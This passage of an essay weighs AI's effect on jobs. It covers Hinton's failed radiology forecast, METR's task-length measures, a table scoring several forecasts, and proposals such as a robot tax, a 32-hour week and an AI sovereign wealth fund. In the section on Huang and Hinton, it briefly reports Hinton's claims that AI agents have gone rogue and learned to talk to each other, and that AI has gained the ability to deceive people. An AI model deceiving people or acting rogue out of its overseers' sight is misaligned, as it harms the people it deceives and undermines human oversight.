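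An effect of a few hundred thousand jobs would be much harder to detect. The unemployment rate fell by half a percentage point in a year for reasons that have little to do with AI. If AI had raised the rate by 0.2 points, or about 340,000 people, and other causes had lowered it by 0.7, the published figures would show the same half-point fall. Researchers therefore have to compare workers who are exposed to AI with workers who aren't, but the two groups also differ in education, pay and much else.

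Some researchers compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, do this for 41 countries, separating the extra demand created by higher productivity from changes in the tasks each kind of worker does. These comparisons are hard to interpret because successful firms may adopt AI sooner and would have hired more people anyway. A firm that adopts AI might also take customers from a rival, which then lays people off, so employment could grow at firms that use AI while falling overall.

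The payroll data end in June 2026 and the American Community Survey data in 2024. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which enough people used AI at work for its effect on graduates to be measurable. If they are right, most of the evidence comes from before that effect could be measured.

Even with better data, researchers could not yet test Hinton's main claim, because he expects displaced workers to run out of other jobs only when AI can do nearly all of those jobs. McCrory found no occupation in the government's catalog in which Claude handles every task. Under those conditions, by both Hinton's argument and the economists', most displaced workers should find other work, as they evidently have.

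## How well Hinton and others have predicted job losses

Employment data can't yet show whether Hinton will be right in the long run, but some older forecasts about AI and jobs can already be checked. The best known is Hinton's incorrect 2016 forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans.

### Ten years of radiology

Hinton made his forecast about radiologists at a machine learning conference in Toronto. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton told people to stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the same tasks better within five years, or ten at most. Hinton compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet.

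The later deadline fell in 2026. By then the United States had about 10% more active radiologists than in 2016, according to Christoph Herpfer, a University of Virginia economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025.

Hospitals also kept training new radiologists. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of a September 2025 article by the researcher Deena Mousa, reports 1,208 training positions that year, up 4% from 2024. It also reports that pay had risen 48% since 2015. Consumer prices rose about 36% over those years, so the real raise was about 9%.

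If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists in 2016, the country would now have more than 5,000 fewer of them. Training takes about five years after medical school, so nobody new would have qualified after 2021, and there are a little over 1,000 trainees a year. Patients already wait longer than they used to. Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026) describes a study of 2.9 million Medicare scans, in which the time between an outpatient scan and its interpretation grew by 27% from 2023 to 2024.

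Hinton's forecast was more accurate about the technology. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays that detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. So AI beat radiologists at one narrow task about a year after his forecast. But models like this can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy in a hospital whose scans they weren't trained on, and only 48% of American radiologists used AI at all in 2025.

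Radiologists who use AI mostly don't let it replace their own reading of scans. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, they use it to decide which scans to look at first, sharpen images and help summarize reports. Some tools add work. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Stanford's Curtis Langlotz points out that radiologists have to check everything a detection program flags and work out which findings are false.

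### What Hinton now says he got wrong

Hinton first backed away from his prediction in 2025, when he told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis. He said he had been right about the direction and wrong about the timing, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

He went further in a June interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), where he called it "a bad prediction" and gave two reasons. First, he had overlooked that demand for health care is elastic, so when AI makes scans cheaper to read, hospitals do more of them. Second, he "didn't know enough about radiologists". He had based his view of the profession on a former student who didn't particularly like people and had taken a job that involved only interpreting scans. Hinton also recalled the forecast as "just a lecture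 at a hospital". He may have been thinking of another occasion, or have forgotten the conference.

Hinton says he was "way early" but still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. He thinks radiologists will advise on a few tricky ones and otherwise discuss treatment with patients. He no longer gives a deadline, so the forecast can't be proven wrong. Asked whether there would be more radiologists or fewer, he said he didn't know.

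A clip of the interview circulated again in September, and Bolt (2026) used it in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* to argue against regulating AI on the basis of experts' guesses. Bolt is right to question experts' confidence, but a failed forecast about radiologists is weak evidence about whether AI needs safety rules.

Hinton's second reason is more convincing than his first. Up to 2024 patients were waiting longer for their results, but they should have been getting them sooner if AI had made reading scans so cheap that hospitals ordered more of them. Demand probably grew mainly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an aging population and wider insurance coverage, both of which Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions. Britain faces the same pressure. *Long-term trends and projections of CT and MRI utilization* notes that the 2025 census of radiologists there found a 32% workforce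 shortfall and demand growing more than twice as fast as the workforce. Gonzalez's October 2026 press release, *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*, still described rising imaging use and heavier workloads in the United States.

### Which other workers the same causes would protect

Radiologists kept their jobs mainly because reading scans is only part of their work, demand for scans grew, and the rules require a doctor.

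Estimates of how much time radiologists spend reading scans vary widely. Mousa's figure is 36%. In a 2009 survey of Irish public hospitals, radiologists spent 32% of their time on teaching, meetings, procedures and other duties, according to *Review of the Irish Radiology Workforce*, which leaves about 68% for reading. If AI took over all the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals would need 64% as many radiologists on Mousa's figure and 32% on the Irish one. So a varied job protects some of the people who do it, but to keep everyone employed, the amount of work would have to grow by more than half on Mousa's figure and roughly triple on the Irish one.

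Most jobs involve a mix of tasks, so this protection is common. It is weakest in jobs such as data entry, where workers do one routine task all day.

Growing demand is less common. Hinton contrasts radiology with call centers, where he thinks demand is "not so elastic" and AI will replace everyone. His interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, replied that companies building customer service AI see calls with human agents getting longer, because AI handles password resets and agents have time to help customers. But if AI took 60% of inquiries, the remaining calls would have to last two and a half times as long to keep every agent busy. Some companies might pay for that, but most run call centers to spend as little as possible on complaints.

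Payment and liability rules are a stronger barrier to replacing radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and nobody is sure who would be liable if AI missed a tumor. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and disagrees, arguing that AI isn't ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale. If Katz is even partly right, some radiologists already have jobs only because of the law. Similar rules protect pharmacists, airline pilots and the accountants who sign audits, but not programmers, copywriters or customer service agents.

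Radiologists would lose two of these protections under the conditions Hinton described at Georgetown. An AI as capable as a person could also talk to patients and teach students, and higher demand for scans would create no work for people. Only the legal requirement would remain, and hospitals would press lawmakers to drop it as AI got better. An economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez similarly said most jobs are reasonably safe as long as AI doesn't reach general intelligence. Radiology is therefore good evidence that Hinton misjudged how soon a capable machine would replace a profession, but weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do everything.

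*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* models the profession task by task and finds job losses unlikely within five years, because growth in scans should offset the time AI saves. In the model, the need for radiologists still grows, but more slowly than it would without AI.

Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a commentary written with Patrick O'Donnell, warns that AI "may be eliminating the way in" by taking over the routine work that new staff once learned from. Both men run training programs and so have a stake in the problem. Their figures also concern technologists, who operate the scanners and whose work AI has hardly touched. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a region its size would normally have.

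### Huang's charge and Hinton's reply

Jensen Huang said on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast on September 23, 2026, that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Dina (2026) reports in *Don't ship the product* that Huang called Hinton's warnings irresponsible and cited the advice about radiologists as a failed prediction.

Huang also argued that gloomy forecasts do harm, because young people may skip college if they think AI will take the jobs they would study for. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, quotes him as saying, "Those predictions are hurtful." The radiology case supports him, since a medical student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have given up a career that now pays more than half a million dollars a year.

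But "all" is an exaggeration, because Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe covers the coming decades and can't have failed by 2026. Huang had better support for saying that the number wasn't based on research, since Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess".

Hinton's reply in the Guardian on October 13 was about catastrophe, and he compared the danger to a bus that might crash. He added that a few years earlier people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of AI agents going rogue and learning to talk to each other, "and it's all happened". Constantin's account of the interview contains nothing about jobs. It is reasonable to defend his statements about catastrophe as warnings about a risk, but that defense doesn't cover his radiology forecast, which he had called completely obvious and attached to a date.

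### Where Hinton was right or too cautious

Hinton's record on the technology itself is much better. He kept working on neural networks when few people believed anyone could make them work, as he recalled on the *Diary of a CEO* podcast in June 2025.

Since then he has mostly underestimated AI's progress. In April 2025 he said that AI had developed faster than he had expected, citing the progress of AI agents (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). Ma reports that he told CNN the same thing that December, singling out reasoning and the ability to deceive people. Kantrowitz's *AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton* again lists AI's faster-than-expected progress among the subjects of the June 2026 interview. Few forecasters volunteer that they were repeatedly wrong, but these are his own recollections of what he used to expect, and they make his warnings more urgent, so they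 are weaker evidence than dated forecasts.

This and his radiology prediction suggest that Hinton tends to underestimate how fast AI will improve and overestimate how fast it will replace people. His forecast of mass unemployment depends on both estimates being right.

### Task length, and why jobs may not follow it

The seven-month doubling time that Hinton gave on CNN matches a figure from METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the tasks AI can do in four steps:

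1. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, that a program can check automatically.
2. They time skilled people doing each one.
3. They have an AI model attempt the same tasks.
4. They estimate how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time.

A model with a time horizon of one hour has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour.

Hinton also underestimated the length of coding projects AI could complete. In December 2025 he said it had reached projects of about an hour, but METR had already estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November. In February 2026, METR's first estimate for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 14.5 hours, with a margin of error from 6 to 98 hours. Companies have released stronger models since. If the length doubles every seven months from 14.5 hours, AI would reach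 month-long software tasks around March 2028, two years sooner than Hinton's starting point of one hour implies.

Employment can change much more slowly than AI's test results. A system that succeeds half the time is useless in most jobs, even if that is an impressive test result. If AI gets each step of a ten-step job right half the time, it completes the whole job about once in a thousand attempts. At 99% per step, it still fails about one time in ten, and someone has to find the mistake. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss wants. Firms also need time to buy a system, rearrange the work around it and let staff leave.

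Employment could also change suddenly after years of stability. Suppose a radiologist takes ten minutes to read a scan. If AI flags possible tumors but the radiologist still has to read every scan and spend a minute on false alarms, each scan takes 11 minutes and the hospital needs slightly more staff. Once the hospital trusts AI to clear half the scans without a radiologist, the average drops to five and a half minutes, and the hospital needs about half as many radiologists for the same number of scans. The software may have improved only a little between the two stages, so steady employment today is weaker evidence about the next few years than it seems.

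### Forecasts that have a deadline

Hinton predicted on CNN that AI would be able to replace "many, many jobs" in 2026, so his forecast runs to the end of December. The prediction is about what AI can do, so low unemployment doesn't refute it, and layoffs alone wouldn't prove it. Hinton didn't say how many jobs he meant or what he meant by "replace". If he meant that AI can do enough of the work for an employer to need fewer people, he was probably right, at least about call centers and some programming. If he meant that AI can do everything a worker does, the evidence is against him, since Anthropic's Peter McCrory found no occupation in which Claude handled every task.

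In May 2025, Dario Amodei made a more specific forecast, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The earliest date he gave, May 2026, passed without job losses on that scale, but the latest is May 2030. For unemployment to reach 10% by then, about 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work, an increase of about 240,000 a month. This is possible, since unemployment rose faster in the recession of 2008 and 2009, but the rate has recently been falling.

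Amodei has also changed his emphasis several times. Lichtenberg reports that in January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people will expand the remaining 10% to fill their time. A month later he said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Hinton endorsed Amodei's original forecast, so both of them will have been wrong if it fails in 2030.

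Senator Mark Warner warned that unemployment among recent graduates could reach 25% in two to three years. Fore first reported the warning on December 4, 2025, so that period ends by December 2028. The latest rate, 5.2%, would have to rise almost fivefold to reach 25%.

By contrast, McCrory said in July 2026 that he didn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI".

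| Forecast | Deadline | Record up to early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI will do radiologists' work better, so stop training them | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | AI wins on some tests; 10% more radiologists, and a shortage | Wrong about jobs, partly right about the technology |
| Hinton, December 2025: AI will be able to replace many jobs | End of 2026 | AI does many tasks, but no whole occupation in McCrory's study | Probably right on a loose reading, not on a strict one |
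| McCrory, July 2026: AI won't noticeably raise unemployment | July 2027 | Unemployment down from 4.2% in June to 4.0% in November | Not due |
| Warner, 2025: graduate unemployment could reach 25% | December 2028 at the latest | 5.2% | Not due |
| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, 10–20% unemployment | May 2030 | 4.0% unemployment; weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Not due |
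| Hinton, November 2025: massive unemployment | None | 4.0% unemployment | Impossible to score |

Amodei and Warner both said "could", so either can say in 2030 that he only described a possibility. If unemployment is 6% next July, McCrory can also defend what he said by blaming interest rates, and economists may need years to work out whether he is right.

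## What Hinton, Sanders and others would do about job losses

Several people have already proposed responses to the job losses Hinton predicts, though it may take years to find out whether he is right. Sanders wants to share out the money AI makes and to slow its development. Warner and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, want to count the jobs lost to AI. Hinton, Amodei and Musk have all discussed paying people whose work nobody needs any more. Congress had passed none of the senators' bills by early December 2026. Any still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

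### A tax on robots

Sanders's staff want a robot tax on large corporations, with the revenue going to workers whom AI harms. In their report for the Senate HELP Committee, they don't give a rate or define a robot. They complain that the tax law Trump signed in 2025 does the opposite, by giving companies hundreds of billions of dollars in breaks that encourage automation.

*The AI Layoff Trap*, a paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, makes a better argument. As Santens (2026) explains in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, companies are in an automation race that none of them can stop alone, even if they know it will hurt them. Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a Pigovian tax, which makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. The harm here is the one Hinton worries about, that people who no longer earn wages stop being customers.

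Suppose each replaced worker's lost spending costs other firms $7,000 a year in profit, and the government sets the tax at that amount. A firm that would save $5,000 by replacing a worker keeps the worker, while one that would save $20,000 replaces the worker and pays the tax. The tax would therefore mainly deter firms from using machines that are only slightly cheaper than people, which are the worst kind for workers in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

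Deciding what to tax is hard, though. In another of his bills, Sanders defines "advanced robotics" as mechanical systems that use AI to work at least partly without direct human control. A tax on those systems would cover a machine that lifts hospital patients but not a chatbot that replaces a call center agent. A tax on all automation would also cover software that helps radiologists read scans and has replaced none of them. A tax on layoffs would miss firms that stop hiring beginners, and the Stanford payroll study found that most of the damage came from this drop in hiring. Rinehart (2025), of the American Enterprise Institute, also saw serious problems with taxing robots.

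A government could get part of the effect of a robot tax by cutting payroll taxes. American employers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages and none on software. Cutting it would make workers cheaper relative to AI, and lawmakers wouldn't have to define a robot. But the tax pays for Social Security and Medicare, so the government would have to replace the lost money.

### A 32-hour week at the same pay

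Santens would let companies avoid an automation tax by sharing their gains, for example through a four-day week at full pay. Sanders would write a shorter week into law. He and Representative Mark Takano of California announced on September 8, 2026, in his Senate office's *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, that they would bring back a bill Takano first introduced in 2021. The bill would require employers to pay overtime after 32 hours a week instead of 40. The 2024 version, the U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, would have lowered the limit in four steps and barred employers from cutting weekly pay as the limit fell.

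Suppose a worker earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week and makes 10 units an hour. That is 400 units a week, at a labor cost of $2.50 each. If the week falls to 32 hours with the same weekly pay and hourly output, the worker makes 320 units and the labor cost rises to about $3.13 each. To bring it back to $2.50, the worker has to make 400 units in 32 hours, or 12.5 an hour, so a 20% cut in hours requires a 25% rise in hourly output.

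| Year after the change begins | Hours before overtime | Output per hour needed, compared with a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| First | 38 | 5% more |
| Second | 36 | 11% more |
| Third | 34 | 18% more |
| Fourth onward | 32 | 25% more |

The first step would come about six months after the bill became law, so employers would have roughly three and a half years to raise output per hour by 25%, or 6.6% a year. At a more ordinary 2% a year, that increase would take just over 11 years, and workers would get no raises beyond inflation during that time unless employers funded them from profits.

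Sanders points out that American workers produce more than five times as much per hour as they did in the 1940s, yet the standard week has been 40 hours since 1940. This is a good argument that people could have chosen more free time. But past productivity gains have gone into higher pay, lower prices and profits, so a shorter week now has to come out of profits or new gains.

Companies that have tried a four-day week mostly liked it. Becker's Hospital Review's *32-hour workweek reaches Senate* describes one set of trials in which revenue rose 35% on average and more than 70% of workers reported higher satisfaction and less burnout. Researchers saw similar results at 41 companies in the United States and Canada. But companies that join such trials probably expect them to go well. An office can make up for lost hours by canceling meetings, but a hospital ward needs a nurse all 168 hours of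 the week. Covering those hours takes 4.2 nurses on 40-hour weeks and 5.25 on 32-hour weeks, so the hospital must employ a quarter more nurses.

The effect of a shorter week on jobs therefore depends on the kind of work. On the ward, it creates jobs and raises costs. In an office where AI raises output per hour by 25%, the shorter week creates no jobs and adds no cost for the employer, but it can save the jobs of the fifth of the staff the firm might otherwise lay off.

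The 32-hour workweek bill that Sanders and Rep. Mark Takano reintroduced covers "nonexempt" employees, those whom federal law entitles to overtime (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act*, 2026). Many salaried accountants, programmers and analysts are exempt, so the bill would leave out much of the office work most exposed to AI.

### Workers or the public as owners

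Sanders's staff propose requiring large companies to give workers a fifth of their stock. They also propose an Employee Ownership Bank, which would provide more than $10 billion in loans, guarantees and other help to workers who want to buy the companies they work for. Workers who own stock gain when AI raises profits, even if their wages don't rise, and they can vote for shorter hours instead of layoffs.

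The gains would be very uneven, however, and graduates who haven't found a job would get nothing. If employees shared a fifth of their company equally, each of the 500,000 employees of a retailer worth $100 billion would get $40,000, while each of the 10,000 employees of an AI company worth $2 trillion would get $40 million.

Public ownership would avoid this problem, and Sanders proposed it in June 2026 in a Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill covers every company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI models, AI data centers, the chips and computers inside them, or advanced robots, though The Next Web described it as giving the public half of OpenAI. Each company would pay a one-time tax in new stock, enough to give the government half of the company. A company with 1 million shares would issue another million, and every existing owner's stake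 would halve. Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* gives the deadline as 90 days.

A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors, who could lawfully put workers' welfare ahead of profit. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders wants these directors to have the power to block decisions that would cause widespread job loss. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments, health care, housing and other needs. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's office, estimates the fund's initial value at $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

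Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the wealth. The fund would also work as insurance, because if AI moved income from wages to profits, the public's half of the companies would become more valuable just as people needed the money. The general idea has supporters beyond the left. OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed public funds, and Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public".

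The $1,000 is doubtful, though, because the fund could not sell its stock and would have to rely on dividends. Companies pay the same dividend on every share, so they would have to pay out $700 billion to send the fund $350 billion. That is about 11 times the latest annual free cash flow of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta combined. Chipmakers could pay some of it, but the companies would probably still have to build far fewer data centers or pay the public far less. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable.

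Raising money would also become harder. Whenever a company issued new shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund the same number, so raising $1 billion would mean issuing stock worth $2 billion. This would hurt companies that depend on investors' money, such as OpenAI. Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI companies offshore. Sanders included rules against moving away to avoid the tax, but they wouldn't stop founders from starting new companies in other countries.

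The most serious difficulty is a conflict of interest. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, says the government can't regulate companies neutrally while it owns part of them. The same conflict applies to jobs, because if replacing workers is the most profitable thing AI companies can do, a commission that stops them also shrinks everyone's check.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), numbered S. 4825, has made little progress. BillTrack50 (2026), a site that tracks legislation, lists one sponsor and, as the last action, the bill's referral to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it.

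### Halting data centers or steering them

Sanders would slow AI down by halting data center construction. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, companies could keep using their existing AI data centers but could not upgrade them, build new ones or continue work on unfinished ones. The halt would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws meeting several conditions. The laws would have to require federal officials to approve AI products before release, prevent new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills, and give the public a share of AI's wealth. They would also have to include policies "to prevent job displacement".

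The moratorium could protect jobs by making AI more expensive. In the economists' models, people keep work because computing power is scarce, so if the supply could not grow, employers would keep using people for more tasks than they otherwise would. The AI companies would also have a strong reason to accept protections for workers, because they could not resume building until those protections were in place.

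One objection is that companies would build data centers abroad. Sanders anticipated this and proposed a ban on exporting AI chips to any country without comparable laws. Since few countries, if any, require everything on his list, the ban would at first cover most of the world. But it could not stop China from building data centers with Chinese chips, so the United States and its allies would probably slow down more than China.

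A moratorium would also put some construction workers out of work immediately. Because so much recent American economic growth has come from AI investment, stopping it suddenly could cause some of the unemployment that Sanders wants to prevent. No law can prevent all job losses from AI, so Congress would have to decide how many were acceptable, and the moratorium would continue until it agreed.

The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, and her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists nine cosponsors. In the Senate text, Sanders cites Hinton on extinction and superintelligence, but cites Musk, Gates, Amodei and other executives for warnings about jobs.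 Hinton signed the superintelligence petition, which doesn't commit him to supporting a halt on data centers.

Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, opposes a moratorium. Gambino reports that when Khanna appeared with Sanders at Stanford in February 2026, he wanted to "steer" AI instead. Khanna favors what he calls a "Singapore model", in which companies keep building data centers but use renewable energy and less water. He also set out seven principles to keep a few oligarchs from capturing the wealth AI creates.

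Khanna and Sanders want many of the same rules and disagree mostly about the order. Sanders would stop construction until the rules exist, which gives companies a reason to support them. Khanna would write the rules while construction continues, which avoids the drawbacks of a halt but lets companies delay the rules. Singapore did both, pausing new data centers in 2019 and reopening applications in 2022 under stricter efficiency standards. Khanna's energy and water standards would do little for workers who lose their jobs to AI, so his principles about wealth matter more to them.

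### Counting the jobs AI takes

Warner and Hawley's bill has support from both parties, perhaps because it would not tax or stop anything. Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025; S. 3108) on November 5, 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, where Sanders is the ranking minority member. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025), major companies and federal agencies would report AI's effects on their jobs to the Labor Department every quarter, and the department would publish the results. MeriTalk adds that the reports would include hiring, retraining and positions left unfilled because of AI.

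Better data would help, since AI could already have eliminated a few hundred thousand jobs without anyone being able to show it. CIO Dive reports that companies would have to count layoffs "largely due to AI", but they often can't tell why a job disappeared. A bank that buys an AI system, loses some customers to a rival and dismisses 100 people in the same quarter could honestly report 100, 30 or none. Its executives might choose the highest number to impress investors, or the lowest if they fear a robot tax.

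Graduates whom firms never hired would be even harder to count. A firm that used to hire 50 beginners a year and now plans to hire 40 has no unfilled positions to report. The Labor Department would learn more by asking firms for facts that don't require a judgment about causes, such as how many people they hired in each occupation, how old those people were and how much the firms spent on AI. Researchers could then look for causes by comparing firms.

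### Paying people who have no work

Hinton has long supported basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. In May 2024, according to the BBC's *We'll need universal basic income*, he said that people in Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, had consulted him and he had told them basic income was a good idea. He thought AI would increase wealth but the money would go to the rich.

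He sounded less enthusiastic in his September 2025 interview with the Financial Times, where he said that basic income "won't deal with human dignity". Fortune and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI is Going to Create Massive Unemployment, Warns AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton* both reported that he had "dismissed" the idea. That is probably too strong. In another interview, quoted in the newsletter post *'Pipe Dreams' … the future of work*, he said "I certainly believe in universal basic income" but didn't think it was enough, because many people get their self-respect from their jobs.

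He has a point, though it applies to some people more than others. A retired teacher can live on a pension without losing self-respect, partly because the teacher worked for it, but a 24-year-old who has never found a job has no such history. Gates's reserved jobs and Sanders's shorter work week would do more for the younger person's self-respect than a check would, provided an employer would hire them. Hinton has not proposed his own remedy for the loss of dignity.

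Basic income is also expensive. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of U.S. GDP. That is nine times what Sanders's fund would pay out at first. If AI had taken most people's jobs, income and payroll taxes would bring in much less, so the money would have to come from the owners of AI.

Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, reports a similar proposal from Amodei, who would fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, but only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. Before that, Amodei wants tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paying jobs.

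A government that rewards employers for keeping workers pays mostly for workers they would have kept anyway. If it pays a firm $2,000 for each of 100 workers and the firm would have dismissed only four, the government spends $200,000 to save four jobs. Wage insurance is better targeted. If someone goes from a $70,000 job to a $50,000 one and the insurance covers half the difference, it pays $10,000 a year.

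Musk has promised much more than Amodei, with a "universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government". He didn't specify an amount, but checks of $60,000 per adult would cost $16 trillion a year, about half of current American output. The government could afford this if robots multiplied output several times over, as Musk expects, and Congress taxed the robots' owners heavily enough, but the checks wouldn't help anyone who lost a job before then.

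### What makes sense if mass unemployment never comes

Wage insurance would be useful even if Hinton is wrong, because people already lose good jobs and settle for worse ones, as many former call center agents have done. Better employment data would also be useful and cost little.

A negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as a person earns more, has the same advantage. Suppose the government guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 40 cents for every dollar of earnings. Someone with no job gets $12,000, someone who earns $15,000 gets $6,000, and anyone who earns $30,000 or more gets nothing. The program stays fairly small while most people have work and grows automatically if they lose it. But it makes extra work less rewarding, because someone earning $15,000 keeps only 60 cents of the next dollar before other taxes.

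In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026) rate 11 policies partly on how well they would hold up in different scenarios. A research paper with the same title uses an automated evaluation to compare 24 policies, and recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax. Because the evaluation was automated, its rankings deserve some of the same caution as the ChatGPT ratings behind Sanders's figure of 100 million jobs.

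Retraining is worth paying for as long as there are jobs to train for. Sanders's staff object that AI may take the new job too. That is a good reason to prefer short courses to three-year ones, but not to abandon training while unemployment is 4%.

Some of Sanders's proposals could make sense even without mass unemployment. A shorter work week makes sense if AI quickly raises output per hour, though it would worsen a shortage of nurses or radiologists. A public stake in AI makes sense if profits grow much faster than wages. The case for a robot tax is much weaker without mass unemployment, because the tax would discourage the use of machines that make people better off. Protecting jobs would also be a poor reason for a moratorium, though Sanders wants one because of AI safety and electricity bills too. A basic income large enough to replace wages would cost trillions of dollars even though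 most workers would still have jobs.

Others would mostly leave the market alone. At a Senate hearing in October 2025, Republicans emphasized innovation while Democrats wanted to protect workers from being left behind, according to the CHRO Association. New work has replaced old work before, which supports the Republicans' position on the total number of jobs. History is less reassuring about particular people, such as graduates who have to start in lower-paying work. Wage insurance would not help these graduates because they have no earlier wage to insure. Amodei's "pro-employment incentives" might help if the government paid them to firms that hire first-time workers.
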